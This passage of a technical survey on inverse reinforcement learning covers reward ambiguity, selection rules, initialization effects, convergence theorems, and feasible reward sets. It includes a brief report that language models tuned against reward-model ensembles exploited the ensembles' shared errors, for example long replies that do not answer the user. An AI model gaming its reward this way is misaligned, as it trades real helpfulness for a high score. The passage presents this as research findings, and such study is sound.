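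The reward chosen by the smallest-norm rule depends on how the analyst scales the reward's features, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, one equal to 1 in room B and the other equal to 1 when the agent presses b. The weights with the smallest sum of squares again give c = 0.55. If the analyst records a press of b as 10 instead of 1, a weight one-tenth as large gives the same reward for pressing, so the rule shifts more of the reward to the button. The result is c = 0.99, which is almost R2. If the analyst instead records presence in room B as 10 and leaves a press of b at 1, the result is c = 0.01.

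Choosing a reward class has a similar effect. The smallest class fits only at c = 0, so adopting it assumes in advance that the agent cares only about the room. This assumption gives a lower error than the smallest-norm rule in the larger class if the true c is below about 0.28, but both fit equally well. The observer would need another source of knowledge about c, such as a prior, to judge whether c is below that value.

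### What repeated training runs show

Few people who train a reward model explicitly choose a selection rule. They start from initial parameter values and use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that most reduces a loss. The initial values then determine which reward they end up with.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let ℓ(r) be any loss that depends on the reward only through the policy it produces, such as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Let d be an unidentified direction. Moving the reward along d leaves the policy unchanged, so ℓ(r + td) = ℓ(r) for every number t. The slope of the loss along d is therefore zero at every r:

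∇ℓ(r) · d = 0

Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of ∇ℓ(r) from r. This gradient has no component along d, so training doesn't change r's component along d. Training moves r to the line of rewards that fit, but the starting value of r determines where on that line it ends up.

The same thing happens in linear regression with more parameters than observations. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the starting point as fixing the component that the data have not "seen", which gradient descent then leaves unchanged. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) extends the argument from squared error to a broad range of losses. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) shows that a suitable starting point can make gradient descent converge to any solution chosen in advance.

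In the room-and-button class, starting with all four values at zero leads to the smallest-norm reward, at c = 0.55. If the demonstrations match the policy exactly, values that start at R1 or R2 never change. If the four starting values are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the final c averages 0.55 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.74τ. This spread adds τ² to the expected squared error at every sample size.

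The spread across runs therefore depends on τ, which the programmer chose. With τ = 1, ten runs would scatter widely along the line. With τ = 0.01, their values of c would typically lie within about 0.01 of 0.55, and someone who took agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would be very confident in the result. The same set of rewards fits in both cases.

A small penalty on the size of the parameters can remove the remaining spread. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent on linear regression with such a penalty ends close to the smallest-norm solution from any starting point. In the two rooms, every run would end near c = 0.55. The runs would agree because they share a penalty, which contains no information about what the agent values.

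These calculations are exact for plain gradient descent on a table of rewards. In a neural network, one parameter affects many rewards at once, so training can move the reward along the line as a side effect of fitting the data. The architecture and the optimiser then help determine which reward on the line training selects. The loss is still equally low everywhere on the line, so more demonstrations of the same kind do not correct that choice.

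Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, give a way to separate the two sources of spread. They split the variance of a trained network's prediction into two terms:

Var = E_S[Var_O] + Var_S[E_O]

S is the random training sample and O is the randomness of training, including the starting point. The first term is the spread between runs on the same sample, averaged over samples. The second is the spread between samples after averaging over runs. To estimate these terms, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width, with ten random seeds for each of the two averages. As the networks grew wider, the spread between samples levelled off and the spread between runs fell.

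The spread between runs is a poor measure of ambiguity because it can fall while the number of unidentified directions rises. In their theoretical analysis, Neal and colleagues give each of N parameters a starting variance of 1/N, so each parameter starts closer to zero in a larger model. In the two-room example, the room-and-button class has four parameters and the largest class has eight. Going from the first to the second therefore lowers the final spread along the line from 1/4 to 1/8, but raises the number of unidentified directions from two to six.

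Neal and colleagues' linear example also differs from IRL in where its unidentified directions come from. A regression with 100 weights and 60 observations leaves at least 40 directions unidentified, but each observation with a new combination of inputs identifies one more. After 100 such observations, the starting point no longer affects the fitted weights. In the two-room building, the agent can only press a or b in A or B, so the observer soon sees every combination of action and room. Further presses make the estimates of the two log-odds more precise but don't identify any more directions of the reward.

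### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a related problem with reward models, which they train to score responses. The training data usually consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption, the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between its score and the other's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt then changes no predicted preference, and that the constant can differ between prompts. If a developer combines several reward models, the median of their scores means little when each model has its own arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore use a selection rule, a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards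 zero.

This free constant complicates one measurement of how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with ten reward models built on one language model and trained on the same data. The variance of the ten scores for the preferred response ranged from 3 to 14 across prompts. Some of that spread may come from prompt constants, which don't affect any comparison. The variance of the difference between two responses' scores on the same prompt would exclude these constants, because they cancel in the subtraction.

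In their own experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues studied choices between responses, where the constants cancel. For each of three tasks and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Five seeds controlled the language model's initial training on general text, and five more controlled its later training on the task. On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On the task of summarising Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

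They then used each model to pick the best of 16 new responses. In the summarisation task and a dialogue task, two models built on language models from different seeds picked different winners more than half the time, at every size. Since only the seeds differed, the disagreement must come from the randomness of training, including the sample of general text each language model was trained on. Equal accuracy on held-out data did not reveal this disagreement, just as it would not reveal the difference between R1 and R2.

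The experiment cannot show how much of this disagreement is ambiguity in the strict sense. All the reward models for a task were trained on the same finite set of labels, and more comparisons might have settled some of their differences, especially comparisons covering the kinds of response on which the models diverged. Testing this would require repeating the training with more and more comparisons from the same source and checking whether the spread between seeds levels off above zero.

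Agreement between the models was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Combining five models with different seeds worked better than using one, particularly when the seeds of the underlying language models differed. But all the models in a group sometimes made the same error. In one case, every model gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. Language models tuned against such a group learned to exploit these shared errors, and those tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

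### Ambiguity and regression noise

Like the noise term σ² in regression, reward ambiguity doesn't shrink as the sample grows. But noise only limits how well anyone can predict the next outcome, and an analyst with enough data can still learn the function f exactly, whereas ambiguity prevents the analyst from learning the reward function exactly.

The two-room building has both noise and ambiguity. The agent chooses *a* in 28.9 per cent of its presses for no reason that the observer can see, so nobody can reliably predict its next press. This noise is equally large under R1 and R2, and its effect on the estimated log-odds averages out over many presses. The ambiguity about c doesn't affect predictions of the next press, but it remains even when the observer knows both log-odds exactly.

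Noise is also the same whatever method the analyst uses; Neal and colleagues describe it as a part of the error that does not depend on the predictor. The error from ambiguity does depend on the method. In the table of selection rules, it ranges from 0 to 1.81 for the same data and true reward. More information about f would not reduce σ², but a single reliable fact about c, such as the agent's indifference between the rooms, would remove the ambiguity completely.

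Noise in the agent's choices is useful in IRL. Because the agent occasionally presses a, the observer can measure the advantage of b as 0.9, which an exactly optimal agent would never reveal. Skalse and colleagues find that when people compare two courses of behaviour, comparisons with random errors of the assumed form also leave less ambiguity than error-free ones, because the frequency of errors depends on the size of the difference in reward. This works only if the errors actually have the assumed form.

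## A 2026 convergence theorem and the directions it leaves out

In the two-room building, more presses reduced the error in the log-odds but not the error in c. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) derives how fast the first kind of error falls with more demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The theorem relies on an assumption about identifiability, and when that assumption fails, it no longer covers part of the error in the weights.

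### The min-max loss

In their setting, each demonstration lasts a fixed number of steps, there is no discounting, and the agent is soft-optimal at temperature β. Let τ be one trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in a demonstration. Adding up each of the d features along τ gives a list of totals f(τ), such as the number of steps spent in room B. Weights w turn these totals into a total reward, w·f(τ). The loss is

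L(w) = J(w) − w·f̄

where f̄ is the average of f(τ) over the n demonstrations. J(w) is the most that any policy can expect to collect under w, counting both the reward and a bonus of β times the entropy of its choices. The loss is therefore large when some policy would do much better under w than the demonstrator did. The name "min-max" refers to the two searches involved, an inner one for the best policy and an outer one for the weights with the smallest loss.

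The gradient of the loss is f(w) − f̄, where f(w) is the expected feature totals of the soft-optimal policy for w. At the minimum, the learned policy and the demonstrator therefore have the same average totals. The loss is convex, so gradient descent will reach the minimum. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss equals β times the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, so minimising it selects the policy in the class that best predicts those actions.

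### Curvature and the rate of convergence

How precisely a sample fixes the weights depends on how sharply the loss bends around its minimum. The Hessian H, a d × d matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Along a direction v in the space of weights, the curvature is

vᵀHv = (1/β) E[(v·Z)²]

where Z adds up, over the steps of a trajectory, how much more of each feature the chosen action leads to than the policy's average from the same state. Curvature is high along v if changing the weights in that direction makes some actions much better than others.

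Sampling affects the loss only through f̄. Suppose f̄ differs from its expected value by Δ. This tilts the loss by w·Δ, and if the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, the minimum moves by H⁻¹Δ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this shift in the Hessian norm, which weights each direction by its curvature:

‖ŵ − w*‖²_H = (ŵ − w*)ᵀH(ŵ − w*)

Here ŵ is the estimate and w* is the minimizer with unlimited data. A shift of H⁻¹Δ has squared norm ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, which averages d*/n over samples. The effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣH⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals.

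This is classical theory for very large samples, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version for finite samples. Once n passes a threshold, the squared error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times d* log(1/δ)/n plus a remainder that falls as 1/n². The main step in the proof is showing that the curvature changes little near the minimum, so that the quadratic approximation holds there.

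If transitions are deterministic and the true reward is in the class, then Σ = βH and d* is βd. With ten features and a temperature of 1, the expected squared error is then about 0.01 after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.001 after 10,000. Random transitions can make d* larger because they add noise to the feature totals without revealing anything about the demonstrator's preferences.

The same rate holds for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trajectory distributions of the demonstrator and the learned policy. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. If the true reward lies outside the class, only the excess over the best policy in the class falls as d*/n, and the error from restricting rewards to that class remains.

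No method can improve on this rate when transitions are deterministic and the reward class is correct. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for any estimator, even if the true weights are known to lie in an arbitrarily small region, some weights in that region give a squared error of at least cβd/n with probability at least one half, once n is large. Their proof uses at least 8ᵈ candidate weights, placed so close together that n demonstrations are not enough to distinguish them reliably. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, so the two bounds have the same rate but differ greatly in size.

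Earlier bounds on the excess loss fell only as 1/√n, including the one in the same two researchers' *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations at that rate, but only ten times as many at the new one. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists comparable results for imitation learning. The number of demonstrations needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε² for several methods that allow a randomly acting demonstrator, and as 1/ε for min-max IRL. The comparison is loose, since the results do not all use the same measure of error.

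### Directions with zero curvature

The tilting argument uses H⁻¹, which exists only if the loss curves in every direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore assume that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss's smallest curvature, λ, is greater than zero.

This is an identifiability condition. The curvature along v is zero exactly when v·Z is zero on every trajectory that can occur. Changing the weights along v then makes no action better or worse than the alternatives in any state the agent can reach. Potential shaping has this effect, as does changing the reward in states the agent never reaches. The directions with zero curvature form the kernel of H, and two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in it.

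The kernel is also the same at every w. A soft-optimal policy gives every action nonzero probability, so the same trajectories are possible under any weights. Changing the weights makes some trajectories more common, but a quantity that is zero on every possible trajectory remains zero.

If the kernel contains more than the zero vector, the theorem still holds on the quotient space, which treats all weights that differ by a kernel direction as one equivalence class. H⁻¹ becomes a pseudo-inverse that ignores the kernel, and λ becomes the smallest positive curvature. The theorem then bounds the error in estimating the equivalence class from the data. The true weights' position within the class doesn't affect the Hessian norm, because the Hessian is zero along kernel directions.

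The Hessian norm roughly measures differences in behaviour. Near w*, the squared error in this norm, divided by β, equals the KL divergence between the learned policy's trajectories and the demonstrator's, up to a constant factor. A small "parameter error" in this norm therefore means that the learned policy acts like the demonstrator, which is a weaker claim than saying the learned parameters are close to w*.

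### Two features, one a shaped copy of the other

A shortened version of the two-room building shows the gap. The agent starts in room A, presses one button, and ends in the room that button leads to. The first feature is 1 if the agent pressed b, and the second is 1 if it ended in B. The two features differ only by potential shaping, because a potential of 1 for ending in B, and 0 before, moves the reward from the press to the arrival.

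At temperature 1, the log-odds of pressing b are w₁ + w₂. Suppose the true weights are 0 for the press and 0.9 for the room, so the agent presses b with probability 0.711. The two totals are always equal, and each has a variance of 0.711 × 0.289, or 0.206. The Hessian is therefore 0.206 times a matrix of ones, and an error of e₁ in the first weight and e₂ in the second has a squared Hessian norm of

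0.206 × (e₁ + e₂)²

Errors that cancel count for nothing. Weights of −50 and 50.9 would have an error of exactly zero.

Suppose the method returns the smallest weights that fit, which approach 0.45 and 0.45. The expected errors are then approximately:

| Demonstrations | Squared error in the Hessian norm | Ordinary squared distance from the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.405 |
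| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.405 |

The middle column is 1/n, which is what the theorem gives for one identified direction. The last column levels off at 0.405, the squared distance between (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 0.9).

### Random transitions can move the estimate

Under a likelihood loss, gradient descent left the unidentified part of the reward at its starting value. The min-max loss behaves differently when transitions are random. Suppose button b opens the door to B only 90 per cent of the time, and the agent gets 1 for ending in B and nothing for pressing. The log-odds of b are now w₁ + 0.9w₂, and all pairs of weights that give the same log-odds still produce the same behaviour.

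In a finite sample, however, the door will open slightly more or less often than 90 per cent of the time. If it opens more often, f̄ contains more arrivals in B than any policy could expect from that many presses. The loss then falls slowly as the weight on the room increases and the weight on the press decreases. It keeps falling in that direction, so its minimum lies at the edge of the allowed region. If the weight vector's length is limited to 10, the estimate ends near −6.2 for the press and 7.9 for the room. If the door opens less often than expected, the estimate ends near 7.2 for the press and −7.0 for the room.

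The slope becomes shallower as the sample grows but is almost never exactly zero, so the estimate is about as likely to land at either extreme with a million demonstrations as with a thousand. Across repeated samples, this looks like enormous variance that does not fall with n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remove the problem by projecting the weights onto the identified directions before computing the loss. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projection and gives this drift as the reason. The projection stabilizes the estimate by setting its unidentified part to zero, which is another selection rule.

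### Weak identification

A direction with small positive curvature is a different problem, because more demonstrations eventually solve it. In the reliable-door example, suppose a light shows the agent that the door is jammed in one demonstration in a thousand. Pressing b then leads nowhere, so the log-odds of pressing it are w₁ alone. These rare cases separate the two weights, so H has full rank. Its smaller eigenvalue, the curvature in the weakest direction, is about 0.000125.

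The ordinary squared distance between the maximum likelihood estimate and the true weights is now about 8,000/n. It is roughly 0.8 at 10,000 demonstrations, when the observer has seen about ten jammed doors, and 0.008 at a million. For these true weights, splitting the reward equally would be more accurate on average until about 20,000 demonstrations. After that, maximum likelihood is more accurate, which it would never be without jammed doors.

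The Hessian norm also gives little weight to errors in weak directions. At 10,000 demonstrations the squared error in that norm is only about 0.0002, although the weights are still poorly determined. Converting a bound in the Hessian norm into one on ordinary distance requires dividing by λ, which here means multiplying by 8,000. The number of demonstrations needed before the theorem applies also grows at least in proportion to 1/λ.

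A yes-or-no test of identifiability doesn't show how closely a wrong reward can match the experts' behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and two actions in which the true reward is 1 for being in the second state. The learner observes experts in two environments. In the first, actions have no effect on where the agent goes, and in the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. Any nonzero effect satisfies the standard rank condition for recovering the reward up to a constant. Yet the true reward with its sign reversed explains both experts almost perfectly, because experts whose actions have so little effect act almost at random under either reward. In a third environment, where actions matter, the reversed reward leads to poor behaviour.

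### What the flat directions cost elsewhere

Villin and colleagues extend the split to a new environment by bounding how much value a policy trained on the learned reward loses there. The bound has two terms. The first falls as one over the total number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second does not depend on the number of demonstrations and is proportional to the new environment's curvature along directions that are flat in the environments where the expert was observed.

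Rewiring the short two-room example so that b leads to A and a leads to B illustrates the second term. The log-odds of b become w₁ − w₂, which the old data did not determine. The true agent would press b 28.9 per cent of the time, while an agent with weights of 0.45 and 0.45 would press it half the time. Collecting more demonstrations in the old building would not change this difference.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, so the leader's behaviour serves as the follower's environment. If the leader's strategy stays fixed, the follower's d reward weights can be recovered exactly only if a matrix of differences between the features of the follower's actions has rank d, which is impossible with d actions or fewer. They note that without this condition, a bound on the ordinary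 distance between the true and estimated weights might never shrink to zero. They also construct a game in which no algorithm that uses responses to a single fixed strategy can reliably find a near-best strategy for the leader, whatever the sample size.

### Checking the rank first

An analyst can find the flat directions before collecting a single demonstration. Since the kernel is the same at every w, it is enough to compute H at w = 0, where the soft-optimal policy picks every action with equal probability. Villin and colleagues do this once at the start of their algorithm. The calculation needs the features and either the transition probabilities or a simulator:

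1. Generate trajectories by choosing actions uniformly at random.
2. At each step, compute how much more of each feature the chosen action leads to than the average action in that state.
3. Add these amounts up along each trajectory to get Z, and average ZZᵀ over trajectories.
4. Compare the rank of the resulting matrix with d.

If the rank is below d, the difference is the number of directions that demonstrations from this environment cannot determine, however many we collect. In the short two-room example with a reliable door, the matrix is 0.25 times a matrix of ones. Its rank is 1 and there are two weights, so one direction remains undetermined.

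For discounted problems, an equivalent test uses linear algebra. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the data determine the reward if no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term. To test this, the analyst places the feature matrix beside the matrix that generates all shaping terms and checks that the rank of the combined matrix equals the sum of the two separate ranks.

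The eigenvalues matter as much as the rank. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors in estimated transition probabilities. Such an error can turn a zero eigenvalue into a small positive one, making a flat direction look weakly constrained.

Random actions also show which directions are flat, but not how steep the others will be for the real demonstrator. In the short example, the variance of the press is 0.25 for an agent that chooses at random and about 0.000045 for one whose log-odds of pressing b are 10. Learning the sum of the weights to the same precision therefore takes more than 5,000 times as many demonstrations from the second agent. Once some demonstrations are available, the analyst should recompute the eigenvalues at the estimated weights.

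The answer also depends on the horizon. Suppose the agent makes ten presses and the demonstration stops at the last one, before the next room counts. An agent that cares only about the room has no reason to prefer b on its final press, while one that likes pressing b still does. This difference makes the two weights distinguishable, so the rank rises to 2. But if the demonstrator does not plan around the deadline, its last press is like all the others, and the check will wrongly count a direction as identified when the demonstrations contain no information about it.

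## Estimating the whole set of rewards that fit

Most of the methods so far return one reward, so they need a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. Another line of work instead estimates the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues began this work in 2021, and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi extended it in 2022 to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then worked out how many samples an accurate estimate requires. More data can make the estimate of the set's boundary more precise, but the set may still be very wide.

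### The form of a feasible reward

These papers assume exact optimality. A task lasts H steps without discounting, and rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Leaving out the label for the step, a reward is feasible exactly when we can write it as

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s')] − c(s,a)

for some function V and some penalty c. The penalty is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others.

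Let V(s) be the expert's long-run value in state s. Any action the expert takes in s must be worth V(s). Any other action a may be worth less by some amount c(s,a), so its value is V(s) − c(s,a). That value also equals the immediate reward r plus E[V(s')]. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for r gives the formula.

The first two terms are potential shaping applied to a reward of zero. The term −c(s,a) replaces the logarithm of the action's probability, which the observer could measure under soft optimality. Here the observer knows only that the penalty c(s,a) isn't negative. In the environment with 50 states and 4 actions, an expert that uses one action per state leaves 50 values of V free at each step, along with 150 penalties that can each be any nonnegative number. Demonstrations therefore rule out many rewards but fix none of the 200 dimensions, whereas a soft-optimal policy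 fixed 150 of them.

The method considers which actions the expert ever takes but ignores how often it takes them, which makes the results sensitive to the assumed model of the expert's behaviour. The agent in the two-room building presses both buttons, so an observer who assumed exact optimality would conclude that the buttons are equally good and reject both R1 and R2.

### Hausdorff distance and width

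Metelli and colleagues compare an estimated set R̂ with the true set R by their Hausdorff distance. Let d(r, r̂) be the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and step. For each reward in R, find the closest reward in R̂, and keep the largest of these distances. Then do the same from R̂ to R, and take the larger of the two results:

D(R, R̂) = max{ max over r in R of min over r̂ in R̂ of d(r, r̂), max over r̂ in R̂ of min over r in R of d(r, r̂) }

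Both directions are necessary. An estimated set that contained every possible reward would have zero error in the first direction, which is why Xu and colleagues' error measure was zero with no demonstrations. It would have a large error in the second, because many of its rewards would be far from any feasible one.

The width of a set is the largest distance between two of its members. In Manski's survey, the true interval of 40 to 60 per cent has a width of 20 points. An estimated interval of 41 to 60 per cent is at a Hausdorff distance of 1 point from the true one. A larger survey reduces this distance but not the width of the true interval.

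Every feasible reward set contains the constant rewards 1 and −1. These are 2 apart, the maximum distance, so every set is as wide as possible. The set is usually still wide when constant rewards are excluded.

For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and ends up in a green or a red room. Button 1 leads to the green room with probability 0.51 and button 2 with probability 0.5. The expert presses button 1. If the buttons pay r₁ and r₂ and the rooms pay g and d, button 1 is optimal exactly when

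r₁ − r₂ + 0.01(g − d) ≥ 0.

One feasible reward assigns 1 to the green room, −1 to the red room and 0 to the buttons. Another assigns −1 to the green room, 1 to the red room and 1 to pressing button 1. We cannot tell which room the agent prefers, however many presses we observe.

If the observer wrongly estimates the probability for button 1 as 0.49, the plus sign in the condition becomes a minus. The estimated set is still only about 0.02 from the true one in Hausdorff distance, because changing each button's reward by 0.02 makes up for the mistake. This error is small compared with the set's width of 2.

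### What the sample bounds count

In Metelli and colleagues' setting, the learner may pick any state, action and step and receive a sampled next state, along with a sample of what the expert does there. An algorithm succeeds if its estimated set is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With S states and A actions, any such algorithm needs, in the hardest environments, an average number of samples of at least the order of

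H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

The theorem assumes the expert's policy is known, so all of these samples are used to learn where actions lead, and none are demonstrations. One query for each state and step reveals a deterministic expert's whole policy. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 queries of the expert, while the lower bound, with its constants, requires about 1.9 million queries of the environment. An observer who already knew the transitions would have the exact feasible set after the 1,000 expert queries. The Hausdorff distance would then be zero, but the width would be 2, and further demonstrations would change neither.

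The S inside the brackets appears because the estimate has to be accurate for every reward in the set at once. The proof uses environments in which an action the expert never takes can lead to about S next states, with some made slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with S, and for each one there is a reward that is highest in exactly the states that became more likely. The learner therefore needs the whole distribution over next states, whereas for one fixed reward it would need only the average value of the next state. The papers from 2021 and 2022 compare each set with a single reference reward from the other set, and their bounds lack this factor.

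A simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination of state, action and step once per round and stops when its confidence intervals for the transitions are narrow enough. This works because the feasible set is stable, in the sense that

D(R, R̂) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

When the learner knows which actions the expert takes, ρ is the number of steps left times the total error in the transition probabilities, maximized over all states, actions and steps. In the button example, the total error is 0.04 and there are two steps, so ρ is 0.08 and the bound is about 0.15, above the actual distance of 0.02.

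Metelli and colleagues leave open what a small Hausdorff distance implies for a reward selected by a particular rule. Averaging over the set requires choosing weights. The set is most useful for conclusions that hold for every reward in it. Every feasible reward in the button example makes button 1 optimal as things stand. If someone rewired button 1 to lead always to the red room, button 2 would become the better choice under some of those rewards but not others, so an observer who reported the whole set would correctly decline to predict the choice.

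### When a smaller class is harder to estimate

Restricting the class of rewards can make the estimate much worse, because the stability result holds for the class of all bounded rewards but fails for some smaller classes. This differs from regression, where a smaller class has less variance.

Metelli and colleagues show this with the button problem. Let ε now stand for the total error in the transition probabilities. The true probability that button 1 leads to the green room is 1/2 + ε/4 and the estimate is 1/2 − ε/4, so 0.51 and 0.49 correspond to ε = 0.04. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state. The agent is in the same state whichever button it presses, so r₁ and r₂ are equal and cancel. The true condition becomes g ≥ d, and the estimated condition becomes g ≤ d. The reward with g = 1 and d = −1 is in the true feasible set, and the closest reward in the estimated set has g =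 d = 0. The two sets are therefore at least 1 apart, however small ε is.

In the larger class, slightly changing the reward for a button could offset a slight error in a probability. State-only rewards don't allow that adjustment, so the error reverses the agent's apparent preference between the rooms.

The next table gives approximate average Hausdorff distances when the observer knows that the probability for button 2 is 0.5 and estimates p, the probability for button 1, from repeated trials.

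| Trials of button 1 | All rewards, p = 0.5 | State-only rewards, p = 0.51 | State-only rewards, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.999 |

With p = 0.51, the error in the smaller class is ordinary estimation error, which disappears once there are enough trials to distinguish 0.51 from 0.5. With p = 0.5, the error grows towards 1 as the number of trials increases. The buttons are equivalent, so every state-only reward is feasible. But in almost any sample, button 1 leads to the green room slightly more or less than half the time, and the observer wrongly excludes half of the rewards.

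The mistake hardly matters for imitation in the same environment. With p = 0.51, an agent that mistook the red room for the goal would press button 2 and lose 0.02 on average. But if each button reliably opened a different door, the agent would lose 2 by making the same mistake.

Two other common restrictions have similar effects. Requiring the same reward at every step can put the sets at least 1/4 apart, again for arbitrarily small errors in the transitions. Some methods require the expert's action to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. If that margin is the largest the true probabilities allow, an estimated probability slightly closer to one half leaves no feasible reward. Metelli and colleagues don't give a general condition for which restrictions are safe. A state-only class may still be worth the risk because it helps identify the reward.

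### One parameter and a million states

The number of parameters in a reward class is also a poor predictor of how many demonstrations it needs. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe an agent that makes a single choice between two actions in one of S states. The first action gives a reward of θ in every state and the second gives zero reward, so the reward class has one parameter. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it takes the second action in one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. The learner has to query the expert in every state to tell these cases apart, so with a million states it needs a million queries, even though the class has one parameter.

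A linear class can also leave nothing useful to estimate. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that the only feasible reward is zero everywhere if no weighting of the features separates the expert's actions from the others at any step.

Both results depend on treating fit as all or nothing. The 2025 paper proposes a graded measure, the return that the expert gives up by not acting optimally for a reward r:

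C(r) = J*(r) − Jᴱ(r)

J*(r) is the highest expected total of r that any policy can achieve, and Jᴱ(r) is the expected total the expert achieves. If the expert deviates in one of a million equally likely states, θ = 1 is infeasible, but C is only one millionth. For rewards with d features, the number of demonstrations needed to estimate C to within ε grows roughly as H³d/ε², regardless of the number of states.

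The graded measure solves an estimation problem but does not remove the ambiguity. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has C = 0.01. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup gives the same C, because the expert's choice gives no information about how those two compare.

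### Unvisited states and untaken actions

More demonstrations can still shrink the set of rewards an observer has to consider. Suppose a deterministic expert reaches a certain state in one run out of 1,000. Until a demonstration includes that state, the observer can't use the expert's action there to rule out rewards. About 4,600 demonstrations give a 99 per cent chance of at least one visit. After the first visit, the observer knows the expert's action and can eliminate every reward under which another action would have been better.

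Later visits to a state show the same action and rule out no more rewards. In *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), which studies learners that have only recorded data, the required number of expert demonstrations therefore depends on how rarely the expert visits its rarest state and not on the desired accuracy ε. More demonstrations reduce finite-sample error, but they cannot shrink the set of feasible rewards beyond what infinitely many demonstrations would leave. The data don't show what the expert would do in states it never reaches, so the paper requires only that the expert achieve the highest possible total return from the start under a feasible reward.

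Actions that a deterministic expert never takes create a different gap, because no demonstration shows where they lead. The 2025 paper gives an example with three states. From the start, action 1 always leads to state 1. Action 2 leads to state 2 with probability q and otherwise to state 1. The expert always takes action 1. A reward that is 1 in the starting state and in state 2, and 0 in state 1, fits the expert perfectly if q = 0. If q = 1, the expert gives up a full unit of reward. Even infinitely many demonstrations are consistent with both values of q, so they can't determine whether this reward fits.

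Data from someone who tries action 2 would settle it, so Lazzati and colleagues add a second dataset from a more exploratory policy. Since that dataset may not cover everything either, they also bound the feasible set between an inner set and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every transition model consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. Their algorithm, PIRLO, uses estimates of the two sets to sort candidate rewards into feasible, infeasible and undecided, with a chosen probability of error. More data from the same two policies make both estimates more accurate but don't close the gap between the sets.

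When the learner has only the expert's data, the inner set is very restrictive. An untried action might lead to the same state as the expert's action, so a reward function is certain to fit only if it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other. This excludes every reward function under which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later gain, as a student does by staying in to study. Lazzati and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson". If the learner knows that an untried action leads to a different state, the inner set can include some reward functions that give that action more immediate reward than the expert's.

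### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Even if we know the transitions completely, we can tell only that an untaken action was no better than the expert's. Its penalty c(s,a) could still be tiny or enormous. But if an imperfect demonstrator sometimes takes an action that the expert avoids, and we know that its mistakes lose little reward overall, the penalty for that action can't be very large.

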